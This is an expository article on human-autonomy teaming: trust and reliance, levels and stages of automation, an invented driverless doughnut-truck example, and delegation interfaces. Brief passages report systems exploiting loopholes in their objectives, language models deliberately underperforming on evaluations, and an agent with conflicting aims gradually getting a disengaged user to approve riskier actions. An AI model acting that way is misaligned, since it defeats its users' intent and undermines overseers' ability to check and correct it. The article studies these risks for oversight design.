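# Human-autonomy teaming: dividing control, setting objectives and calibrating trust

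## The user, the autonomous system and the trust between them

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of how people work with machines that choose some of their own actions, such as delivery robots, unmanned aircraft, self-driving cars and software agents. It draws on human factors engineering (the study of how people operate equipment), robotics, computer science and the psychology of teams. Anyone who hands a task to such a machine must decide who controls which part of the work, what objective to give the machine, and how much to rely on it.

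*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these roles with an invented example. A driverless truck carries doughnuts across a road network to a customer while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal them. The truck's software estimates the gang's location from roadside sensor readings. A dispatcher decides whether to send the truck, but does not know the software in detail and cannot control it once the truck has left. The dispatcher is the user, the person who gives the system its task. The truck and its planning software are the autonomous system. The engineers who built it are its designers, and they may never meet the dispatcher.

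### From automation to teaming

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define automation as technology that selects and transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Because this definition includes making decisions, decision-making cannot be what separates automation from autonomy. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish the two by authority. Automation does a narrow job that its designers programmed in advance, and it has no control over the conditions under which it works. Autonomy has some authority to direct its own actions toward a goal, and it can respond to situations its designers did not foresee. Their example is a pilot who readily relies on an autopilot but would be very reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman, although the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases.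 Unlike the autopilot's job, the drone's is neither rigid nor easy to check, so the pilot has to wonder whether the drone will help when needed.

The line between automation and autonomy is not sharp. Lyons and colleagues concede that all machines run algorithms and that the distinction lies in the eye of the beholder. They also count learning among the marks of autonomy, so the doughnut truck would hardly qualify, since its software in its basic form keeps the same model of the roads and the gang from one run to the next. But the software chooses its own route, turn by turn, which is enough to raise the questions of control and trust. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) offers a more workable test, which is to ask of any function: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A spacecraft component that shuts itself down when it detects a fault is highly autonomous in that function,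 while a person who may act only on an order has little autonomy in carrying it out. Scales of "levels of autonomy" try to grade autonomy function by function.

Supervisory control is the older name for a person overseeing a capable machine. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who distinguished it from direct teleoperation, in which the operator steers the machine remotely. Under supervisory control, the machine decides and steers for itself, and the person monitors, adjusts or reprograms it from outside. In a 1976 description that the National Academies committee quotes, Sheridan and Johannsen had the person watch whether operations were normal, diagnose difficulties and step in when something went wrong. Teaming adds communication from the machine to the person. NASA researchers whom the committee cites ask for two-way communication about goals and reasons,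 transparency about what the automation is doing, and interfaces that let the operator reassign functions as the work goes on. By 2020 there was a modest body of experiments on such teams. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020) found 76 articles that met the criteria for their review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. The review reserves the term for people and autonomous agents that depend on each other in pursuing a common goal, where the agent directs itself to some degree and has a role of its own.

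By that standard, the dispatcher and the truck are barely a team. The dispatcher makes one decision and the truck does the rest, which is close to the simplest form of supervisory control.

Some researchers would drop the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose case the National Academies committee reports, argues that "teammate" overstates what designers can deliver and may mislead users. He prefers terms like "supertool" or "active appliance", which keep the person plainly in charge. The committee replies that a teammate is defined by its function. A soldier's map is not a teammate, because it has no interdependent part in the work, but a search dog can be one, even though it doesn't have its handler's authority. The committee also admits that current AI systems fall substantially short of a good teammate. Both sides want the human to stay in charge, so they disagree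 mainly about whether the word leads users to expect too much, which experiments could test.

### Autonomy as delegation

It is more useful to think about autonomy in terms of what a user hands over. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* is about unmanned military vehicles, but it starts from how human supervisors have delegated for millennia. The supervisor sets the agenda, loosely or in detail, gives the subordinate some authority over how to carry it out, and remains responsible for the outcome. This works only if the supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do, and if the two share a language for tasks, goals and limits. Miller names five kinds of instruction that this language should allow, each with a matching duty for the subordinate. The third column applies them to the truck.

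| The user supplies | The system's duty | On the delivery run |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: a state of the world to bring about | Reach it by any available means, or report that it cannot | Get the doughnuts to the customer |
| A plan: a series of actions | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | Take the river road, then the second left |
| A constraint: states or actions to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it cannot | Keep off the bridge |
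| A stipulation: states or actions to include | Include them, or report that it cannot | Pass the depot on the way |
| A policy: a statement of what is better and worse | Work for the best result by that measure | Better late than stolen |

The first two rows differ more than they appear to. A truck that follows its planned route into the gang has followed its instructions if it was given a plan, but it has failed if it was given a goal.

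Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call these instructions, taken together, the user's intent frame. They consider a system autonomous to the extent that it can meet the intent frame, by whatever means. On this account, a system is transparent to a user who supervises it if the user can tell whether it can do the task as asked. It doesn't have to lay out all its reasoning, which would seem to defeat the purpose of a system built to spare users that reasoning. The dispatcher, for example, needs to know whether the truck will get through, but doesn't need to follow the route-planning algorithm.

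Israelsen and colleagues later argued that an assessment should cover both what a system achieves and how it achieves it. A truck may have a good record on small road networks but lack the computing power to plan well on a large one, and the dispatcher could not learn this from the record alone.

Researchers have since applied the same framing to software agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, clear intent and some means of establishing trust. Miller leaves overall responsibility with the supervisor, whereas Tomašev and colleagues speak of transferring responsibility, a difference that matters when someone has to answer for a lost cargo. They also sort tasks by how easy the results are to check and to undo.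 A proof that a computer can verify requires little trust in whoever produced it. A doughnut run is also easy to check, but only afterwards, when nobody can undo a theft, so the dispatcher has to trust a forecast when deciding.

### The trust cycle

Israelsen and Ahmed describe the relation between user and system as a loop. It begins with an assurance, which is any property or behaviour of the system that raises or lowers the user's trust. Suppose the truck's software reports a 45 per cent chance of reaching the customer. The report lowers the dispatcher's trust, the dispatcher cancels the run, and the truck stays in the depot. Tomorrow's forecast, and tomorrow's run if there is one, will move the dispatcher's trust again. An assurance need not be a message: a truck that visibly keeps its distance from the gang provides one as well. (Engineers also use the word for formal evidence that a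 system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed set that sense aside, because such evidence serves certification and ordinary users often cannot relate to it.)

How quickly the loop completes depends on what the user can do. Israelsen and Ahmed's own example is a military version of the doughnut problem, in which an unmanned vehicle leads a convoy away from a pursuer. During the run, the supervisor can question the vehicle's choices, switch its planning from aggressive to conservative and give it new information about the pursuer. If a doubtful supervisor makes the switch, the vehicle changes its route and the supervisor sees the result immediately. The doughnut dispatcher can only send or cancel, so the loop completes once per run. In both cases the model covers only the user's trust in the system and leaves out any estimate the system might form of the user.

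Trust and reliance are separate points on this loop. Trust is an attitude, the user's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake. Reliance is a behaviour, what the user does, such as sending the truck or taking over the controls. Lee and See insist on separating them because the literature had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour alike. In the sequence they adopt from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, which guides an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who equated trust with use would therefore record that operator as distrustful.

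Experiments support the distinction between the trust people report and how they behave. Dzindolet and colleagues, whose work Israelsen and Ahmed cite, found that feedback about a system's performance tended to raise reported trust, but people's behaviour did not match their reports. In a study by Chien and colleagues that Lyons and colleagues describe, people complied twice as often with a path planner's proposals to re-route an unmanned aircraft once they could see its reasons, and the earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should calibrate users' behaviour and worry less about the trust they report. This advice is sound, but behaviour alone does not reveal its cause. For example, a dispatcher who sends every truck may trust them all or may be too busy to check.

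In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give two examples. Pilots did not take over from the autopilot even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is neglect or under-use, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

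False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. They can outnumber true alarms when a designer sets an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. A roadside alarm might sound on 99 per cent of checks when the gang is near and on 5 per cent of checks when it is not. If the gang is near on 1 check in 100, then 10,000 checks produce 99 true alarms and 495 false ones. Five alarms in six are false, so a dispatcher who starts ignoring them is behaving reasonably.

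Abuse, the third term, is a fault of designers and managers, who automate functions without due regard for the consequences for the people who must work with the automation. The operator is left with whatever tasks remain. For example, a company might put one dispatcher in charge of two hundred trucks because the software allows it. Israelsen and Ahmed use the word more loosely, for any inappropriate choice to deploy a system in a given setting. The original sense is worth keeping because, according to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse. In such cases, retraining the operator would not correct the design or management decision that caused the problem.

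Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust, which they take from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does, including its reliability and its record at achieving the user's goals. Process is how it operates, especially whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. The dispatcher might know that the truck completed 45 of its last 50 runs (performance), that it plans from current sensor readings (process), and that its designers meant it for deliveries under pursuit (purpose). People also reason from one basis to another, and trust that rests on only one is fragile. For example, a dispatcher who knows only the truck's record has no basis for trusting it in a new city.

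Purpose is the hardest of the three to establish for a machine, because its actual objective can differ from what the designer intended. Tomašev and colleagues point to systems that score well by exploiting loopholes in an imperfectly specified objective, in ways that defeat its intent. They add that language models have deliberately underperformed on evaluations in controlled tests. A user who knows only what the designers wanted should therefore be cautious about inferring what the system will do.

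### The delivery run as a Markov decision process

The way the truck's software represents the task helps show what a forecast about the truck could include. Israelsen and colleagues model the run as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of sequential choices under uncertainty.

The state, $s$, is what the software tracks at one moment, here the positions of the truck and the gang. If each is at one of 50 junctions, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 states. The action, $a$, is one of five moves: straight on, left, right, back, or stay put. Because the gang moves unpredictably, the same action can lead to different next states. The transition model gives the probability of each, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there, which is what "Markov" refers to. If patchy sensors leave the gang's position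 uncertain, the software works with probabilities over positions instead, which is a harder version of the same problem.

The reward function, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, scores each step. Israelsen and colleagues set it at −100 for every step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck and +1,000 on arrival. They chose these numbers arbitrarily, and doubling them all would leave the truck's behaviour unchanged. A truck that arrives after four steps totals 1,000 − 400 = 600, one that arrives after twelve totals −200, and one that the gang catches after three totals −1,300. A dispatcher can learn little from these totals without knowing what counts as good enough.

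A policy, $a = \pi(s)$, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest value, and value here is an average over everything that might happen:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an arrival bonus of 1,000 four steps ahead is worth about 656 now. On a large map, checking every action in every state takes too long, so designers settle for approximate policies.

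It is sensible for a planner to maximize average reward, but the average gives a dispatcher little information. Suppose there are two policies, with no discounting. The first always arrives after nine steps and scores 100. The second takes a shortcut. With probability 0.65 it arrives after two steps and scores 800, and with probability 0.35 the gang catches the truck after two steps and the score is −1,200. Its average is also 100 (0.65 × 800 − 0.35 × 1,200), so the planner ranks the two policies equally. A dispatcher with a valuable cargo has a reason to prefer one of them, but can see it only in the spread of outcomes, the probability distribution $f(z)$ of the total reward $z$ over many possible runs.

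Israelsen and colleagues obtained such a distribution by simulating one delivery problem 10,000 times under an optimal policy. The totals fell into two clusters, one for runs in which the truck arrived and a slightly larger one for runs in which the gang caught it. Better planning could not have helped, because the task itself was hard and the policy was already the best available for that map and those starting positions. A dispatcher who saw both clusters and knew the lowest acceptable total would have had good grounds to cancel.

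## Choosing which functions the system performs and at what level

The delivery run can be divided between people and software in several ways. A person could make only the launch decision and leave the rest to the software. The truck could also leave by itself unless someone stopped it, or a driver could choose the turns with the software's estimates on a screen. To compare such arrangements, a designer splits the job into functions and asks how much of each the machine should do.

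### The ten-level scale

Most later work starts from a list of ten ways to split a decision between a person and a computer, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up for remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which differs slightly from the original at the lower levels.

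| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
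| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person |

Authority to act shifts from the person to the computer in the middle of the scale. Up to level 4 the computer only advises. At level 5 it can act, but only with consent. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects. If the dispatcher is on the telephone and doesn't respond when a recommendation to send the truck appears, the truck stays in the depot at level 5 but leaves at level 6. At level 7 the person can no longer stop the action beforehand. From there to level 10, the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. The scale thus combines authority with information, but a designer may want to set these separately, for example by having a truck that nobody can recall still report its position at every junction.

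In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan describes the list as an answer to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The list names the possible arrangements but gives no method for choosing among them. Critics complained that it didn't tell designers how to use it, and Sheridan replies that the original report never meant to.

### Four stages, each with its own level

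Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens supplied a method in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They observed that the ten-level scale mostly concerns choosing and carrying out an action, whereas machines also help people notice things and make sense of them. They therefore divided any function into four stages, modelled on a simple account of how people process information:

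1. Acquiring information: sensing, filtering and highlighting data.
2. Analysing it: combining data into an assessment or a prediction.
3. Deciding: choosing among possible actions.
4. Acting: carrying out the choice.

Each of the four stages can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In a hospital, for instance, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. A hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still have a physician choose the treatment, or do the reverse.

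The designer picks a trial level of automation for each stage and first checks how it would affect the person. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, lists four areas to check: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill degradation. Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Complacency is a failure to check a machine because it usually works, and skill degradation is the loss of abilities that the person no longer practises. If a trial level does badly in these areas, the designer changes it. The designer then applies secondary criteria, which include the machine's reliability, the risks of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits with other systems. These may change the level again, so the designer may need to repeat the process.

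The order matters because a reliable machine can still leave its supervisor unable to cope when it fails, and a designer who began with reliability might never consider the supervisor's part of the job. The procedure relies on qualitative judgement and doesn't produce a number. Parasuraman also reviewed computational and formal models of people working with automation, and described combining them with this kind of judgement as an important task for future research.

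The procedure might give the following result for the delivery run. The numbers come from the ten-level scale, which only loosely fits the first two stages.

| Stage | On the delivery run | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collect the roadside sensor readings | 8: collects by itself, shows raw readings on request | Polling every sensor by hand would swamp the dispatcher, who still needs a way to check a suspicious reading |
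| Analysing | Estimate the gang's position and the chance of arrival | 7: computes by itself, always reports | Nobody can simulate thousands of runs by hand, but the dispatcher must see the forecast to use it |
| Deciding | Send or cancel | 5: recommends, waits for approval | Nobody can undo a theft, and one decision per run adds little workload and keeps the dispatcher in practice |
| Acting | Drive to the customer | 7: drives by itself, reports each junction | The dispatcher has no remote controls, but the reports inform the next run |

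Driving also involves decisions, because the truck picks a turn at every junction. Route choice is a separate function with its own four stages, and a designer who wanted a human driver to pick the turns would give it a separate table.

The choice between levels 5 and 6 for the launch decision shows how reliability and the cost of error enter. Take 100 runs that the software recommends, and suppose that 5 of them will end in theft for a reason the software has missed, such as a dead sensor. Suppose also that a dispatcher who has to approve each launch spots 3 of the 5, while one who has thirty seconds to veto it, with other trucks to look after, spots 1. A theft after three steps scores −1,300 and a cancelled run scores 0. Waiting for approval then loses 2 × 1,300 = 2,600 points over the 100 runs, and the veto arrangement loses 4 × 1,300 = 5,200. The difference is 26 points per run. Since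 each step on the road costs 100 points, approval is worth having if it delays the truck by less than about a quarter of a step. (This leaves out any good runs that the dispatcher cancels by mistake.)

If better sensors cut the hidden failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, the same calculation gives about 5 points per run, and the case for waiting looks much weaker. But this assumes the dispatcher would still spot three in five bad launches when they are five times rarer, which research on automation gives good reason to doubt.

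### What high levels cost

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate partly because they regard human operators as unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails. As the National Academies committee summarises her argument, more advanced automation makes the person's contribution more crucial while making the person less likely to have the manual skill to provide it. Taking over is also likely to involve a high workload and advanced thinking. The person has to diagnose an unfamiliar situation, possibly in a hurry, after a long period of watching.

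Monitoring the system is difficult too. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) noted the growing number of jobs that give operators a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. A dispatcher who has approved two hundred uneventful launches is in that position. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

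Individual experiments bearing on her claim gave conflicting results, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation on a task such as process control, air traffic control or supervising unmanned aircraft. Onnasch and colleagues counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage or extended to a later stage. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and runs from +1, when the orders match, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

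| Measure | Studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. Both performance results were statistically significant, while the result for situation awareness was barely significant and the result for workload fell just short. Because tau compares rankings, it measures how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. The analysis therefore supports the claim that losses after a failure grow as automation increases, but a designer can't use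 it to determine whether those losses outweigh the routine gains. That requires knowing how often failures occur and how large the loss from each is, as in the calculation for the truck.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the trade-off becomes steeper, and they located it between analysing and deciding. In the six studies whose conditions crossed that boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They attribute the steeper trade-off to people losing familiarity with the situation when the machine chooses actions for them. This is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the values for the individual studies show that it can have come from only two of the six, both by Onnasch, Manzey and their colleague Reichenbach. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, though the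 trade-off did not seem to depend on expertise.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which reports one of the 18 experiments, found that automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. Across all the levels in that experiment, however, Onnasch and colleagues recorded workload rising with the degree of automation. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The effect of automation seems to depend heavily on which part of the task the machine takes over, and sharing a stage between person and machine is not always a safe compromise.

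Onnasch and colleagues did not find the medium level of automation that designers have often hoped for, one with most of the benefits and few of the costs. Each step up seemed to add some risk. They advise keeping the person involved to some extent in deciding and acting where taking over after a failure is a serious concern. The National Academies committee similarly judged intermediate levels better for situation awareness than full automation, but generally not good enough to solve the problem. The committee expects AI to harm situation awareness least when it helps people understand events, and most when it performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting. The settings in the truck's table follow this pattern, with high levels for sensing and analysis and a lower one for the launch decision.

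Donald Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that poor feedback, rather than too much automation, causes the problems. He discusses a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated, with little to alert the crew, until it no longer could and the aircraft rolled into a dive. A human co-pilot who had to make increasingly large corrections would probably have mentioned it. On this view, the designer could leave the autopilot's level of automation alone and have it report when it is having to compensate heavily. Similar feedback would help the doughnut dispatcher before the launch if, for example, the software reported that three sensors had stopped sending data. But feedback reaches only people who are paying attention, and automation usually exists so that they can attend to something else. The National Academies committee makes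 this point about transparency in general. Better feedback therefore reduces the drawbacks of a high level of automation without removing them.

### Levels for AI agents

Software agents built on language models have revived interest in levels of autonomy, because the same agent can work under close direction or almost alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

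| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps when called on | Planning by the user; no action without the user's request or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over or edit at any time | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
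| 3 | Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences, and asks for changes instead of taking over | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Requests for approval; conditions the user can set for when the agent must ask |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity log | An emergency off switch |

To show that the level is a choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools and the request constant. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. With the user as operator, the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports while the user decides what to read. With the user as consultant, it drafts a plan, asks which literature to explore further and revises the plan in response. With the user as approver, it picks the sources and datasets itself and interrupts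 only for things like a password. The last two arrangements can look alike because in both the agent asks the user about the final report. But it asks the consultant an open question about what the report should contain, and asks the approver only to accept or reject a format it has already chosen.

Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. It is also separate from what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The delivery truck doesn't fit any one level, because the dispatcher is an approver before the launch and an observer afterwards, and lacks the off switch that level 5 requires. A designer who applied the framework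 strictly would have to add a way to stop the truck.

The approver's role carries a particular risk, which Feng and colleagues call meaningless rubber stamping. A user who has little to do except approve may stop reading the requests, and may then approve something harmful. They add that an agent whose aims conflicted with the user's could exploit this by gradually getting a disengaged user to approve riskier actions. They offer no solution and list the problem among the open questions for developers. The truck calculation shows what is at stake. Approval was worth 26 points a run only because it led the dispatcher to spot two more bad launches in every hundred. A dispatcher who approves everything spots none, and the approval step then adds delay and a misleading record of human oversight. (How often people accept a machine's wrong advice is a question for the later section on measuring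 reliance.)

Feng and colleagues similarly warn that pass-or-fail safety tests can overstate the difference in risk between agents. Suppose one agent can earn money entirely on its own, and another needs a single approval from its user to do so. Such a test of autonomous earning would rate the first as more dangerous, but the two pose similar risks if users readily give that approval.

They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. A new tool or setting would require a renewed certificate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement round by round until it reached a required success rate. However, an agent that lacks the skill to finish alone would fail the first round, and so would one designed to stop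 and wait for permission. The evaluator would have to check the logs to tell them apart.

Some of the 2026 work moves away from fixed classes. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing levels are too coarse, depend on subjective judgement and cannot follow a system as it changes. It instead calculates a score for each task from three kinds of recorded interaction: delegation, in which one party hands a task over; consultation, in which the agent asks for information or approval; and collaboration, in which both work on the same task. The score was tested in a simulation of the beer game, a standard exercise in which the companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, and higher autonomy helped companies near the production end but harmed those near the customer. This is only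 one simulated game, but the result fits the view that autonomy differs from competence and that more of it is not always better. Continuous scoring would reveal an agent that had gradually stopped consulting its user. It would be less useful for detecting rubber stamping, because a log can show that the user clicked "approve" but not whether the user read the request.

The user also has to know which role applies. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which treats autonomy as one of five dimensions for comparing agents, describes a study by Shome and colleagues of how people understand the agents they use. Some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over, and many were unsure of their own role. Users can act as observers even when the developer designed the agent for collaborators.

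### The dispute over levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy, arguing that levels focus too much on the computer and too little on its collaboration with the operator. A year later, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson, included levels among its myths. The paper denied both that autonomy is a single quantity that a machine has more or less of and that machines can simply substitute for people.

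The point about substitution is the most fundamental. Functions depend on each other, so moving one from the person to the machine changes the rest and creates new work. When the software takes over forecasting, the dispatcher no longer has to track the gang but now has to judge whether the forecast is any good. The entry "analysing: level 7" describes what the machine does and omits this new task. Johnson and Bradshaw later helped to develop interdependence analysis, which starts from what each party needs from the other. The next section covers it with other methods for joint work.

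A person can gain control over a system without making it less automated, though a single scale can also suggest that more of one always means less of the other. Suppose the doughnut company adds a radio link to its trucks so that the dispatcher can tell them to turn back. The trucks still plan their own routes and do everything else they did before, but the dispatcher has more control.

The National Academies committee reports a four-part reply from David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have worked with levels for decades. First, levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share a function. Second, they let experimenters vary automation systematically and measure its effects on workload, situation awareness and performance. Third, they need not be fixed, since a system can change level while it works. Fourth, designers have to make the decisions that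 levels describe anyway. The last point is hard to dispute, because somebody has to decide whether the truck leaves when the dispatcher doesn't answer. Asking "level 5 or level 6?" is a compact way to raise that question. Designers have long used levels in this way. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a list of levels from high to low.

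The committee writes that Kaber and Endsley "refuted" the critics, but the matter is less settled than that. Kaber himself has questioned how useful levels are in design, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, suggests ways to simplify and elaborate the model that address some of his concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face, because models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The Onnasch meta-analysis doesn't resolve that objection, because most of its data came from students doing simulated tasks. The case for using levels as a vocabulary is therefore stronger than the case for using them to predict performance in a control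 room or a dispatch office.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, tries to keep the vocabulary and add the joint work that the critics found missing. It begins with an eight-level NASA scale from 2003, which grades observing, orienting, deciding and acting separately. These steps correspond roughly to the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The framework gives each level a name, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6, and notes whether the person is in the loop, on the loop (watching and able to step in) or out of it. It then connects the levels to team design patterns, which are reusable templates for dividing the work. Each pattern lists the expected advantages and drawbacks and what the person and the machine must each be able to do, which leaves room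 for new duties such as judging the forecast.

Van Tuijn and colleagues tried the approach on a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They built one interface for level 4 and another for level 6, and had two naval experts work through a scenario with rising time pressure. Neither level was best throughout. They then designed a mixed pattern and showed it to two more experts. In this pattern the system gathers and interprets sensor data largely by itself, and ranks possible actions but lets the operator overrule the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically and refers safety-critical ones to the operator. The experts favoured this mix. Feedback from four experts can show that a design makes sense to practitioners, but not that it improves performance, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that their claims for the mixed pattern still need a full evaluation. They also note that operators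 may lose track of who is in control when levels are mixed.

Designers should check what the system does at each level of the framework as well as the level's label. Van Tuijn and colleagues class level 4 as "in the loop" because the person selects the task, but if the person selects nothing within a set time, the system goes ahead with its own proposal. Their interaction design likewise counts an action as "human-approved" when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown runs out. If a dispatcher had stepped away from the desk, the truck would leave and the launch would be recorded as approved. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the countdown belongs at level 6, where the system acts unless the person objects in time.

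## Delegating tasks, working jointly and changing who is in control

A table of functions and levels records who does what, but not how the dispatcher and the truck work together day to day. The dispatcher can delegate the run and leave the truck to carry it out, or the two can work jointly, both contributing to the same task while it is under way. Both arrangements need a rule about who may change the division of work once the truck is on the road.

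### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, model delegation on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who have all learned it, work out the details on the field. Their interface, Playbook, relies on a task model that the user and the system share. The model is a tree in which each task divides into subtasks, down to actions the machine can perform directly. The user can give instructions at any level of the tree.

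Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator first picks one of three named missions, such as "Airfield Denial". The task model already specifies that this mission includes flying in, attacking and flying out, so the operator doesn't have to specify them. The operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, then presses "Finish Plan". A planning program fills in the rest, or reports that it can't, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. The shortest workable instruction took five selections. An operator who wants more control can open any phase and choose the formation, the altitude limits or the waypoints.

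The same delivery order could be given at three depths.

| Depth | The dispatcher's order | Left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Play only | "Deliver", with the customer's address | Which truck, when to leave, the route, how to respond to the gang |
| Play with some details | "Deliver" to the same address with truck 3, before noon, by the river road | The exact departure time, the turns on either side of the river road, how to respond to the gang |
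| Full plan | Truck 3 leaves at 11:40, takes the river road and the second left, waits two minutes at the mill junction, then goes straight on to the customer | Steering and speed |

More detailed orders take the dispatcher longer to give. If the three orders take 10 seconds, 40 seconds and 3 minutes, sending out 20 trucks takes just over 3 minutes with plays alone and an hour with full plans. A dispatcher who writes full plans for only the two trucks with difficult routes needs 9 minutes. More detail also leaves the software less room to adapt. If the gang reaches the mill junction at 11:45, a truck with a full plan will still stop there for two minutes. Miller therefore expects a system that takes orders during a mission to keep checking whether the plan can still succeed, and to report when it can't.

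Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook in three experiments, published in 2005. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call automated plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both. In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could mix plays with manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and in whether one command could address several robots. People did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when they supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight.

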